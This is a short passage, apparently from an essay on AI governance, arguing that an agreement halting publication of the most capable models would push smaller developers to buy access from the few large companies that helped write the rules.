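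Many smaller developers would face a different problem. They train no large models and build products on models that others have published, so they would have no declarations to file or inspectors to admit. But if an agreement stopped the publication of the most capable models, they would have to buy access from the few large companies that had helped write the rules.
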